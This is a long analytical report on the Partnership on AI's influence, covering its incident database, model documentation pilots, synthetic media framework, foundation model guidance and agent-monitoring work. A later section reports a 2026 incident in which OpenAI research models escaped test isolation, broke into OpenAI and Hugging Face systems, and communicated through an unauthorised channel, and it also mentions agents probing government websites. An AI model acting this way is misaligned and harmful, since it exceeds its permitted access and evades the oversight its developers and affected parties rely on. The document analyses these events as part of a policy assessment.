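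The most informative study so far, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), combined this database with two others and compared 1,901 incidents with the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or elections. The study relied on language models to classify the incidents, though their classifications closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100.

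The law behind those filings protects investors, so companies had no duty to report harms that were unlikely to cost them money. But Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. Outsiders will therefore probably still depend on journalists and volunteers to learn about most of them.

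## From recommendation to company practice: model documentation and synthetic media

Most of the Partnership's work, unlike the AI Incident Database, consists of recommendations that it can't force companies to follow.

Lyons still expected companies to comply with standards they had helped to set. She told VentureBeat in 2019 that this would provide "a measure of accountability in and of itself". She was counting on the engineers and researchers who make decisions about AI tools every day. She wanted companies to give them more power, and the Partnership would supply them with research and advice. She described this as one of several mechanisms the Partnership was trying to develop.

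Lyons did not break her theory into steps, but it is easier to test that way:

1. **Take part.** A company sends staff to help write a recommendation.
2. **Endorse.** The company publicly supports the result.
3. **Change a procedure.** People at the company work differently because of the recommendation.
4. **Report.** The company publishes what it has changed.
5. **Face a check.** Someone outside the company confirms the report.

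Only a changed procedure counts as uptake, and outsiders will seldom learn of a change that the company does not report.

Facebook and Microsoft took part in an early example of company involvement, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Lyons cited in her reply to Access Now. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's tenth-anniversary timeline, the organization began its work on media integrity with this contest in 2019, together with the BBC and WITNESS.

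### ABOUT ML: writing down how a system works

The Partnership launched ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles) in spring 2019. According to AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019), the project was meant to define best practices for transparency in machine learning.

Documentation has two parts, as Tanjaya (2024), in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, explained: the documents themselves, which the Partnership calls artifacts, and the processes by which people write them. A common artifact is the model card, which accompanies a model and typically covers:

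- what the model is and what its developers intend it for;
- its likely limitations;
- the datasets and settings that the developers used in training;
- the experiments they ran and how the model performed in tests.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that reads X-rays. The model card could show whether the developer tested the software on children. If the card reports results only for adults, the hospital knows that it should run its own tests or use the software only for adults. But the process for updating the card matters as much as the card itself, because a card describes one version of a model. If the developer retrains the model and nobody updates the card, the hospital will rely on old results.

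Deb Raji and Alice Xiang edited the first draft with support from outside researchers such as Hanna Wallach, Meg Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, according to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML origin story*. The draft collected the main themes of recent research on documentation. The staff then asked for public comments. At a meeting of all partners, they also held a session on what helps or hinders documentation inside organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*.

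They also used Diverse Voices, a University of Washington method that uses panels to gather opinions from people often overlooked in technology policy. Partnership on AI's *Who Is This Project For* lists three groups represented on the panels in late 2019: ordinary users of expert systems, members of low-income communities, and people who decide which systems an organisation buys. The reference document came out in 2021.

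### Three pilots

The Partnership then tested its advice with three organisations that wanted to improve their documentation.

Biologit, an Irish start-up, was building a product that collects information on drug safety from medical journals. Its staff had already written many documents, using ABOUT ML as one of their guides, but they still had questions about what they were documenting, why and for whom. Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* describes a pilot in which the staff attended biweekly online workshops, kept a weekly diary and answered a survey at three points. Afterwards Bruno Ohana, the chief technology officer, said it had helped to write down what they wanted to document and for whom, and that the documents were now "more targeted and more relevant".

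The United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) reviews predictive models that humanitarian teams voluntarily submit. A moderator guides each team through a technical and an ethical review, for which the team fills in a model card. OCHA then publishes a report on the model. During the pilot, OCHA's staff found that they needed to involve the teams earlier. The teams understood how their models worked, but not always the ethical implications.

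Intuit, a large financial software company, wanted to automate much of its documentation. Its staff had trouble getting information from the teams that owned models and data, and hoped to bring the documents together on one in-house platform. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2024), the pilot produced three themes for action, including standardising how different teams create documents.

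Biologit is the clearest case of uptake, because its staff used the Partnership's material to write their documents and then changed what they wrote. OCHA and Intuit mainly worked out what they ought to change. The evidence comes from the participants, and the Partnership, which published it, wanted the pilots to succeed, though it also included some unflattering answers. One Biologit employee complained that staff created most documents ad hoc, "or often long after a release".

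Tanjaya reported that participants in all three pilots often struggled to keep documents up to date. They rated the time required as high and the financial cost as low or very low. This is a problem for Lyons's theory even if companies are sincere. Endorsing a recommendation takes little work, but someone has to update the documentation whenever a model changes, for as long as the company uses it.

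The pilots are also a poor test of whether companies follow standards they helped to write. Lyons told VentureBeat that the committee for ABOUT ML included many of the industry's "heavy hitters", so by her theory the large developers should have been among the first to adopt it. None of the Partnership's founding companies ran any of the three pilots. They may have improved their documentation without a pilot, but it would be hard to credit ABOUT ML for that, because the Partnership had collected ideas already in the research literature.

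Other evidence suggests that companies have stronger motives for disclosure than loyalty to recommendations they helped draft. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) found that AI developers publish little about their models' effects on society, and that what they do publish is often superficial. Its interviews showed that companies often gave low priority to disclosures, such as where their data came from, unless these helped them win users or comply with regulation. Biologit fits this pattern, since drug safety is highly regulated.

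By 2024 governments and international bodies were also asking for documentation. According to *Principles to Practice*, Partnership on AI's annual report for 2024, John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi compared the documentation requirements for foundation models in eight policy frameworks. They looked for places where the requirements might not work together, now or in the near future, and recommended a common baseline. If one government wanted a developer to describe its training data by source and another by subject, for example, the developer would have to document the same data twice.

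A common baseline would save companies work, which is a more dependable reason to support it than a sense of obligation. Where a framework is binding, a regulator can also provide the outside check that ABOUT ML lacks. But complying with a law would not count as adopting ABOUT ML.

### The synthetic media framework

Synthetic media is images, audio or video that someone has generated or altered, usually with AI. On 27 February 2023, after feedback from more than 100 organisations and individuals, the Partnership published its recommendations in *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023). WITNESS, one of the groups that helped to shape them, explained in *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) that it wanted them to reflect threats that at-risk communities around the world had identified.

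The framework has 20 numbered practices. Three apply to everyone, such as working together against harmful uses. The others depend on what an organisation does:

| Role | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| **Builders**, such as toolmakers and open-source developers | Tell users what a tool can do and what its risks are; give them ways to disclose that content is synthetic; publish rules on ethical use and try to enforce them |
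| **Creators**, such as studios, artists and activists | Explain how they got consent from the people shown; disclose synthetic elements, especially if not knowing about them would change how the audience sees the content |
| **Publishers**, such as broadcasters | Label synthetic content clearly; make sure the people shown have agreed to its distribution; act promptly after publishing something harmful by mistake |
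| **Platforms**, such as social networks | Look for harmful synthetic content; label it, show it to fewer people or remove it; tell users what they may post |

Publishers and platforms should also disclose that content from other people is synthetic when they confidently detect it. A company can have several roles at once. For example, a social network that offers its users an image generator is both a builder and a platform.

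Much of the wording is soft. Builders should "take steps" and "make best efforts", and their technology should make manipulation as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism". A company could do little and still truthfully claim to follow this advice. The recommendation to publish a policy is much firmer, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

#### Labels for people and records for software

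Disclosure can be direct, meaning that viewers or listeners can notice it, as with a label, a visible watermark or a spoken disclaimer, or indirect, meaning that it is embedded in the file for software to read. One form of indirect disclosure uses C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A tool that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits. If someone later alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Another method hides a pattern in the pixels of an image.

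The two kinds of disclosure can work together. For example, a toolmaker's software embeds a record in a picture when it generates it. When a user uploads the picture to a social network, the network reads the record and displays a label. If the user uploads a screenshot instead, the record is gone. A hidden pattern may survive the screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it. The Partnership acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make disclosure last reliably.

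No company can solve the problem alone, because the network needs the toolmaker to embed a record, and that record is of little use to viewers if the network ignores it. This is a good reason for builders, creators and distributors to write one framework together. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview *Can AI be developed and used responsibly*, the Partnership said it had wanted to show, for example, how a decision by a model's developer could affect a newsroom much later. It also said the framework was not a replacement for regulation.

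According to the Partnership's anniversary timeline, conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting inspired the coalition behind C2PA. If so, those conversations could matter more than anything in the framework. But this is the Partnership's own claim, and the companies might have founded the coalition without that meeting.

### What supporters had to do

Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch. Synthesia, an AI video company, was one of them, and its *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* lists the others as Adobe, the BBC, the dating company Bumble, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, TikTok and WITNESS. The number later rose to 18, with new supporters including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

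Supporters agreed to join a "community of practice" and to contribute a case study or analysis every year. The online version, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes the framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". The comparison is a little generous, since courts enforce many constitutions, whereas the Partnership ruled out auditing or certifying supporters.

The case studies appeared in three rounds:

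- **March 2024:** ten from the launch supporters, and an eleventh that the Partnership wrote itself.
- **November 2024:** five from Meta, Microsoft, the authentication company Truepic, the child-safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford University, as Partnership on AI (2024) announced.
- **2025:** three from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa.

Every supporter therefore published a case study, a good result for a requirement with no penalty. But each published only one, although the original commitment was yearly. When the second round came out, Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* described the commitment as a single "in-depth case study". The Partnership called the third round the final one.

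According to a Partnership on AI press release, CBC News explained why it had decided not to use AI to hide a source's identity, and D-ID described how it had obtained consent to digitally recreate victims of domestic violence. OpenAI's case concerned disclosure in images from its DALL-E generator. Other organisations could learn from these decisions, but each supporter chose its own example, so a collection of good examples is not evidence that these companies usually behave well.

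### Google's case study

Google's submission, published by the Partnership on AI as *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, shows how much a company can report without confirming that it follows a recommendation.

Google used its own research to decide when to show people a label. It recommends a prominent label when deceptive content carries a high risk of harm.

Google argued that in some cases a simple label stating whether someone used AI can make it harder for users to judge what to trust. For example, people might doubt a genuine flood photograph whose colours a news agency had adjusted with AI if it carried the same "made or edited with AI" label as a picture of a flood that never happened. Google added that platforms would find it harder to identify and label synthetic content as the amount grew.

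In its framework, the Partnership had advised distributors to disclose synthetic content whenever they confidently detect it. Google's approach seems narrower, though the two may be compatible, since the framework also allows notes that give context instead of a yes-or-no label. Google used part of its required report to dispute one of the recommendations, which is useful to the Partnership because it had promised to revise the framework as it learned more. But Google credited its own research for the approach, so the case is weak evidence that it adopted the framework's recommendations.

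The Partnership published the submission and drew lessons from it and the other cases, but it did not audit supporters, so nobody was responsible for testing Google's claims. Outsiders can't judge whether the policy works, because they can see which posts carry a label but not how often Google's systems detect synthetic content and leave it unlabelled.

A check on supporters would also miss the people most likely to cause harm. The Partnership's own case study examined fake audio in elections in Slovakia, Pakistan and the United States. According to Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, only the makers of the Pakistani recording had applied both disclosure and consent. People who want to deceive voters have no reason to join a voluntary framework, so its effect on elections depends on whether toolmakers and platforms can hinder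 them.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

By 2026 the Partnership could list several cases in which companies may have followed its recommendations. According to its anniversary timeline, Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data enrichment (the human work of labeling and checking data for AI systems) in 2022, and Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when releasing the language model OPT-175B that year. The DeepMind entry is a claim that the company changed a procedure, but Meta's citation shows only that its researchers knew of the norms. Each entry is one line long and does not describe what the company did before.

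The Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub and its annual report at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Both are meant to produce better evidence. Finlay described the proof the field lacked as "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". The Hub will collect organisations' accounts of their actions, progress and outcomes. For model documentation, the action might be deciding to publish model cards, the progress might be the share of models that have one, and the outcome might be fewer customers using a model for something it does badly.

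The organisations will report on themselves. The Partnership will run the Hub, starting with its own partners and later inviting others, and will track promises made at international summits. The Partnership names among the early contributors BBC StoryWorks, which had made a video series about AI with it, and the think tank New America, with a series on AI for middle powers. Neither contribution seems to involve a developer changing how it builds or releases a model. Partners are also helping to fund the work.

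The annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", will assess whether the actions in the Hub have produced results. A working group from inside and outside the partner network will guide its method and editorial direction. The Partnership calls the report independent, but the Partnership runs the Hub, and some of the organisations the report assesses may be paying for the work, so it will be independent mainly of any single organisation.

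It is unclear whether anyone will verify the entries. Finlay used the word "verified", but the July announcements do not specify what evidence an organisation must provide, who will examine it, or what happens if a claim is false. A few days earlier, Finlay had compared AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests. An entry that a company writes about itself is closer to a manufacturer's description of its car than to a crash test.

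The Partnership has already tried a kind of assessment that is less rigorous than an audit but more informative than promotional material. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 public documents for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) to see what 13 AI developers disclose about the effects of their models. They divided four practices into 19 narrower activities, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A few leading developers had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, but the public still did not know how common serious incidents and other harms were.

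This method can establish whether a company has published information, but not whether the information is true. The ratings also require judgement. The web summary rates the other developers' progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Still, the reviewers chose which companies to examine, so a developer could not avoid a poor rating by staying silent. The annual report would be much more useful if it selected companies the same way, because companies will be keener to tell the Hub about their successes than about recommendations they ignored.

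Once the Hub opens to the public in spring 2027, outsiders could check at least some entries if each one describes the old and new procedures and links to documents. Repeating the assessment every year would also let readers look up an action from the 2027 edition and see whether the organisation had reported an outcome by 2029.

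## What influence the Partnership had on frontier AI development

In 2023 the Partnership drew up recommendations for developers of foundation models, including frontier models, the most capable of their time. It was trying to advise companies earlier than reviews of their disclosures, which come after a model has been built and released. It published a draft in London on 24 October, about a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. More than 40 institutions took part, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. At the launch, the Partnership said the contributors included technical experts from Meta and Microsoft (Partnership on AI, 2023).

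### How a developer gets a list of practices

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines, but no developer is supposed to read them all and work out which ones apply. The web version, Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, selects them after the developer has answered three questions:

1. **What type of model is it?** A specialised model does one narrow thing, such as generating music. The advanced class covers chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. A "paradigm-shifting or frontier" model goes significantly beyond the current state of the art. In doubtful cases the developer should choose the higher class.
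2. **How will the company release it?** With open access, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. With restricted access, people use the model through the company's own website or programming interface. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use it. The last option is a research release, which demonstrates an idea and would need much more work before commercial use.
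3. **Is it a major update?** A company that adds video to a text model, for example, should go through the relevant guidelines again.

The website then displays the practices for that combination. "Baseline" practices are the suggested minimum and "recommended" ones go further.

The lists differ a good deal. The developer of an openly released music generator should have security that matches the model's low risk. The developer of a frontier model with restricted access should have comprehensive security from the start of development and test whether attackers could break in or corrupt the training data.

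Some of the advice for frontier models applies before training. A developer should forecast what the model will be able to do, start with smaller versions, and write a "pre-systems card" that discloses its plans for data, testing and risk management. Ideally, it would also write a safety case, an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop.

This was fairly ambitious for 2023, but companies have a lot of room to interpret it. They classify their own models, and they can leave information out of their public reports if they think sharing it would be harmful enough.

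### An openly released frontier model

The Partnership wrote that its guidance becomes more extensive for more capable models and for more widely available ones. However, its website gives no list of guidelines to a developer who selects "frontier" and "open access". It has two short paragraphs advising the developer to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open access once it can demonstrate adequate safeguards. The full set of 22 guidelines applies only to frontier models with restricted access.

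This is because once people have their own copies of a model, its developer can't limit how often they use it, block a criminal's account or retire the model. But a company that has already decided to release a model openly gets less help with a frontier model than with a music generator.

Meta, one of the Partnership's founders, made such a release in July 2024. It published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Mark Zuckerberg called the first frontier-level open-source AI model. Since the Partnership has no list for this case, the closest comparison is with its practices for frontier models under restricted access:

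| Practice in the Partnership's list | What Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Try the model in limited settings before full deployment | Released smaller Llama 3 models in April, then published the largest model's weights on its launch day |
| Test for dangerous uses, with outside experts | Reported such tests, including whether the model helped people plan cyber, chemical or biological attacks |
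| Publish the "key ingredients" | Published the design, computing power and training method, but described the training data only in general terms |
| Control access and filter content | Set licence terms and offered a separate safety filter, which developers could leave out |
| Measure environmental impact | Published estimates of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Restrict or retire the model if necessary | Could stop distributing it, but could not recall copies |

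Meta therefore followed much of the Partnership's guidance, but not its clearest recommendation for an open frontier model, which was to restrict access first. Meta could reply that Llama 3.1 was not a frontier model. The Partnership lists Llama and even GPT-4 as examples of advanced models, and Llama 3.1 405B had roughly caught up with the best restricted models without clearly passing them. But one sign of a frontier model is that its developer lets it carry out actions, and Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to use tools such as web search. The Partnership has no procedure for deciding which classification is correct.

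The practices that Meta did follow are weak evidence that the Partnership influenced it. In July 2023, three months before the Partnership published its draft, Meta had already promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous uses and report on their limitations.

People also disagree about whether Meta should have waited. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain standards, which mostly come from the habits of closed-model companies, discourage the open release of capable models. The Partnership's list partly shares this problem, because several of its practices assume that the developer controls access. In April 2024 the Partnership acknowledged that research had not yet found open models significantly riskier than closed ones, though it worried that open models might make it easier to produce sexual images of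 children or of people who had not consented.

In November 2024, four months after Meta's release, the Partnership expanded the guidance to advise companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, since these companies can still act when the original developer has lost control. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) came with checklists for advanced models with open access, frontier models with restricted access, and frontier models in closed development, but still had none for open frontier models.

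The Partnership had also planned to publish yearly examples of how companies applied the guidance. The follow-up publications it lists, the latest from November 2024, include a workshop report and an analysis of who does what in the supply of AI models, but apparently no example of a company's release. The OECD lists the guidance in its catalogue of tools, along with the AI Incident Database. This listing shows that people outside the Partnership know about the guidance, but not that any developer uses it.

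### The arrangements that frontier developers used

By the time the Partnership published its draft, the largest developers had made several other arrangements. On 21 July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and sharing information about risks.

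Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and good practice on frontier safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Civil society groups can't become members, because membership is for companies that develop frontier models.

Companies also wrote their own safety frameworks, starting with Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI that December. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and must add stronger safeguards before going further if a model reaches the threshold.

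| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Partnership's guidance | The Partnership's staff, with companies, academics and civil society | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies and the Biden administration | Nobody with a formal mandate | No set penalty, though a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deception |
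| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | The members themselves | No public penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | Mostly its own staff and board, sometimes with outside evaluators | The company decides, and it can also change the framework |

None of these arrangements gave an outsider the power to stop a release, although some American states have since passed laws that make parts of the companies' frameworks enforceable. The frameworks differ from the Partnership's guidance mainly because they assign work to people inside the company, while the guidance lets each company decide who does what. Under the frameworks, the engineers who run a test know which result requires action, and the executives have publicly announced that threshold.

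But a company can also reorganise the people responsible. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That page is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so the details may be wrong.

The Forum's founding announcement named the Partnership and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as initiatives making important contributions, and said that the Forum would look for ways to work with them. The Partnership in turn recommends the Forum as a resource on how to assess new risks and test models. This suggests a division of labour in which the Forum, the developers' own body, handles the technical methods and the Partnership collects views from a wider group. It also leaves the work that most affects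 frontier safety with the Forum, which has no civil society members.

The guidance can't have shaped the White House commitments, the Forum or Anthropic's first framework, since all of them came earlier. Later frameworks could have drawn on it, but Anthropic's already included their central mechanism, a threshold that triggers safeguards. Anthropic publicly thanked ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, which tests whether AI systems can act autonomously, for its contribution to that first framework. So at least one frontier developer was willing to credit an outside group for a specific contribution.

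### Detecting failures in AI agents

The Partnership's more recent safety work is about AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only producing text. The Partnership published three papers on agents in September 2025. The one closest to frontier development, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, has 13 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub.

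Real-time failure detection means that software watches an agent while it works, flags unusual behaviour, and either stops the agent or calls a person. Monitoring can take place before an action, during it, or across a series of steps. The last kind matters because every step may look harmless when the sequence is not. Three factors determine how much monitoring an agent needs:

- **Stakes:** how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, while changing critical code is high-stakes.
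- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action. A payment or a deleted record may be impossible to get back.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less predictable ways than one with a fixed procedure.

For example, an agent that handles a small firm's invoices could draft reminders with little supervision, because a person can correct a draft. But before the agent pays a supplier, a monitor could compare the supplier's bank account with the firm's records and hold the payment if they differ.

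Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and too many false alarms would overwhelm the people who handle them. The paper therefore leaves open whether the market will give companies enough reason to adopt monitoring.

Monitors also need records to examine. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, which its website featured in November 2026, the Partnership found that the software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need. This finding is useful to a bank or hospital that buys agents, but less relevant to how a frontier developer trains and tests them. According to its *Agents of Change*, the Partnership is also developing a broader framework for monitoring agents.

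### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that only OpenAI's staff could use.

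The Partnership had published a checklist for this kind of system 20 months earlier. It applies to frontier models in the closed-development class, which covers models that a company uses only internally. But none of the Partnership's 22 guidelines is specifically about keeping a model inside its test environment. The security guideline covers unauthorised access to a model and leaks of it, but not a model gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems, as OpenAI's models did.

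The paper on real-time failure detection was more relevant to the problem. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. Ideally, a monitor that looked across agents and steps would have noticed this and stopped them. However, the paper gives "a sandboxed or test environment" as an example of a setting in which an agent's actions are reversible and so need less monitoring, which is true only while the agent stays inside that environment. The other two factors, stakes and affordances, would still have pointed to close monitoring of agents that were practising cyberattacks.

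The incident does not show whether OpenAI had applied the paper that its employee helped write. The company may have ignored it, or it may have had monitors that failed.

The outside investigation also went to other organisations. In July, under pressure from AI executives to publish details, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and under the oversight of its own safety committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). When OpenAI published its report on 26 August, two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the Partnership took part.

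This is not very surprising, because investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done and why, which is the kind of work METR does and the Partnership does not. The Partnership would also have been an awkward choice because OpenAI presumably pays it membership dues.

OpenAI's decision to publish was compatible with the Partnership's guideline on incident reporting, which recommends telling regulators and partners about critical incidents, but OpenAI would probably have published something even without the guideline. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, and competitors and journalists were demanding an explanation.

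### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, a decision it described in *Path to Astra* the following month. In late September it announced a broader pause on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

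OpenAI's own failures to contain its agents are an obvious cause of each pause. The Partnership's guidance does tell developers to adapt their plans when tests reveal risks, but almost any pause would fit such general advice. The guidance sets no threshold for stopping training and no condition for resuming it. Someone at OpenAI arguing for a pause in August would have found more support in the company's own framework and the records of the attack than in the guidance.

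### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, who sat on the Partnership's first board, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes the evaluators as having "employee-like access".

In 2023 the Partnership had made a weaker recommendation, that developers of frontier models with restricted access should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test a model before its release. An embedded evaluator could also see what happens during training, or while staff use a model that the company never releases, and this would have mattered in July.

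It is hard to credit the Partnership with the idea. Many researchers had asked for better outside access, and Amodei's time on the board ended years before the guidance existed. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* doesn't list Anthropic as a partner. Finlay called for stronger independent evaluation in her interview with GZERO Media, but the interview appeared more than two weeks after the essay.

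### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and the Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Each company should:

- have internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
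- set up an internal team to oversee these controls;
- get an outside party to assess its safety practices;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from both.

The accord is clearer than the 2023 commitments about who does the checking, although the company hires the checker and faces no legal penalty. The Center for AI Safety thought the four commitments went little further than what frontier developers had already promised.

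It paid more attention to another sentence, under which the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Amodei had warned that competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, and had asked the government for a narrow waiver. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If the accord protects such meetings, that could be its most important effect.

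This sentence is uncomfortable for the Partnership, which was founded in 2016 largely so that competitors could meet regularly and agree on good practice. OpenAI, Google and Meta are still partners, but the published accounts of the accord mention only the companies, their assessors and the government. Three of the six signatories, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia (which had joined in 2017), are missing from the Partnership's latest list of partners, so it would not have been an obvious place for all six to meet.

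On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. One purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is close to real-time failure detection, but after the Hugging Face incident anyone could have thought of it without a paper from 2025.

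The accord may still create work that suits the Partnership. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells these audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Partnership has published a map of the organisations that assess AI systems, with recommendations for strengthening the field. It could bring auditors, companies and civil society together to write minimum qualifications. There is no sign so far that the signatories have asked it to, and in November its homepage did not mention the accord, the pauses or the Hugging Face incident.

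### Influence that leaves no trace

Companies rarely explain where their internal rules come from, so the Partnership may have had more influence than anyone can document. The OpenAI employee who worked on the agents paper and the Meta and Microsoft experts who helped with the guidance could have taken ideas from that work back to their colleagues. Lyons claimed this kind of influence in 2020 without naming the companies.

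One way to look for the Partnership's influence is to check whether companies followed a recommendation that few others had made. Outside testing can't show this, because the White House, researchers and the companies themselves all supported it. The pre-systems card is a much better example, because its name is unusual and developers would use it to disclose their safety plans before building a model, whereas most companies publish a system card at release. The Partnership would have a strong claim to credit if a large developer had started publishing such cards, but none seems to have made a practice of it.

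This test can't detect a developer that writes these cards but keeps them private, or one that changed its monitoring after reading the agents paper. Hidden influence is most plausible in these cases, because people from the companies helped write the advice and it was technical enough to use. It is much less plausible for the pauses and the accord, which had clear and recent causes of their own.

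### Whether the Partnership set out to control training

A defender of the Partnership could argue that it didn't fail to control how companies train frontier models because it never tried to, and this is largely right. The companies founded it to share research and good practice, and most of its programmes are about other subjects, such as jobs and the media. It presented the guidance as a complement to regulation and a starting point for further work. It had no authority to inspect data centres, and most of its 150 partners don't train frontier models.

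But the defence covers only control, and the Partnership did try to influence the development of frontier models as well as the release of finished products. It recommended that developers disclose their plans before development begins and argue that the model is safe enough to develop. It also wrote a checklist for models that never leave the company, and in a 2023 press release it claimed to be taking the lead in this area. So it is fair to ask whether developers followed its advice, and there is little public evidence that they did.

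## How the Partnership dealt with governments

Developers can ignore the Partnership's guidance on frontier models unless a government makes it law. The Partnership has advised governments since at least 2018. Critics think such work delays or weakens laws because officials come to believe that companies are already dealing with the problem. Supporters think it helps prepare better laws because legislators need definitions and tests that someone has to work out first.

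The European Union and several American states now regulate frontier developers, so the Partnership has clearly not replaced the law. It is harder to tell whether the Partnership delayed regulation or helped governments prepare for it, because both can start with experts explaining AI to officials.

### Congress, visas and technical standards

The founders said in 2016 that the Partnership did not intend to lobby. On 18 April 2018 Lyons testified at the third in a series of congressional hearings on AI, this one about public policy. She neither supported nor opposed any bill. She told the subcommittee that Congress's support for "diverse and nuanced conversations" would be important, and invited its members to help the Partnership choose what to work on. The Partnership would pay for independent studies of good practice and write material on where the technology was heading.

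This caution was understandable, because Lyons had been in the job for only about six months and the working groups were just starting. But a legislator would have learned little from her testimony about which rules to write.

Lyons was more direct in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat. Giving her personal view, she said that "almost no government is prepared to make policy in the right ways" on many questions about AI, mostly because governments lacked the technical capacity to understand the field. She wanted technologists and policymakers to work together more, which she thought would also benefit technology companies because the rules would reflect what was happening in the field.

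A government that lacks expertise can hire its own experts or consult outside ones. Lyons had been an in-house expert at the White House, but the Partnership can only offer outside experts. Officials who depend on outside experts may find that many of them work for the companies the rules would cover. The Partnership's academics and nonprofits reduce this problem but do not remove it.

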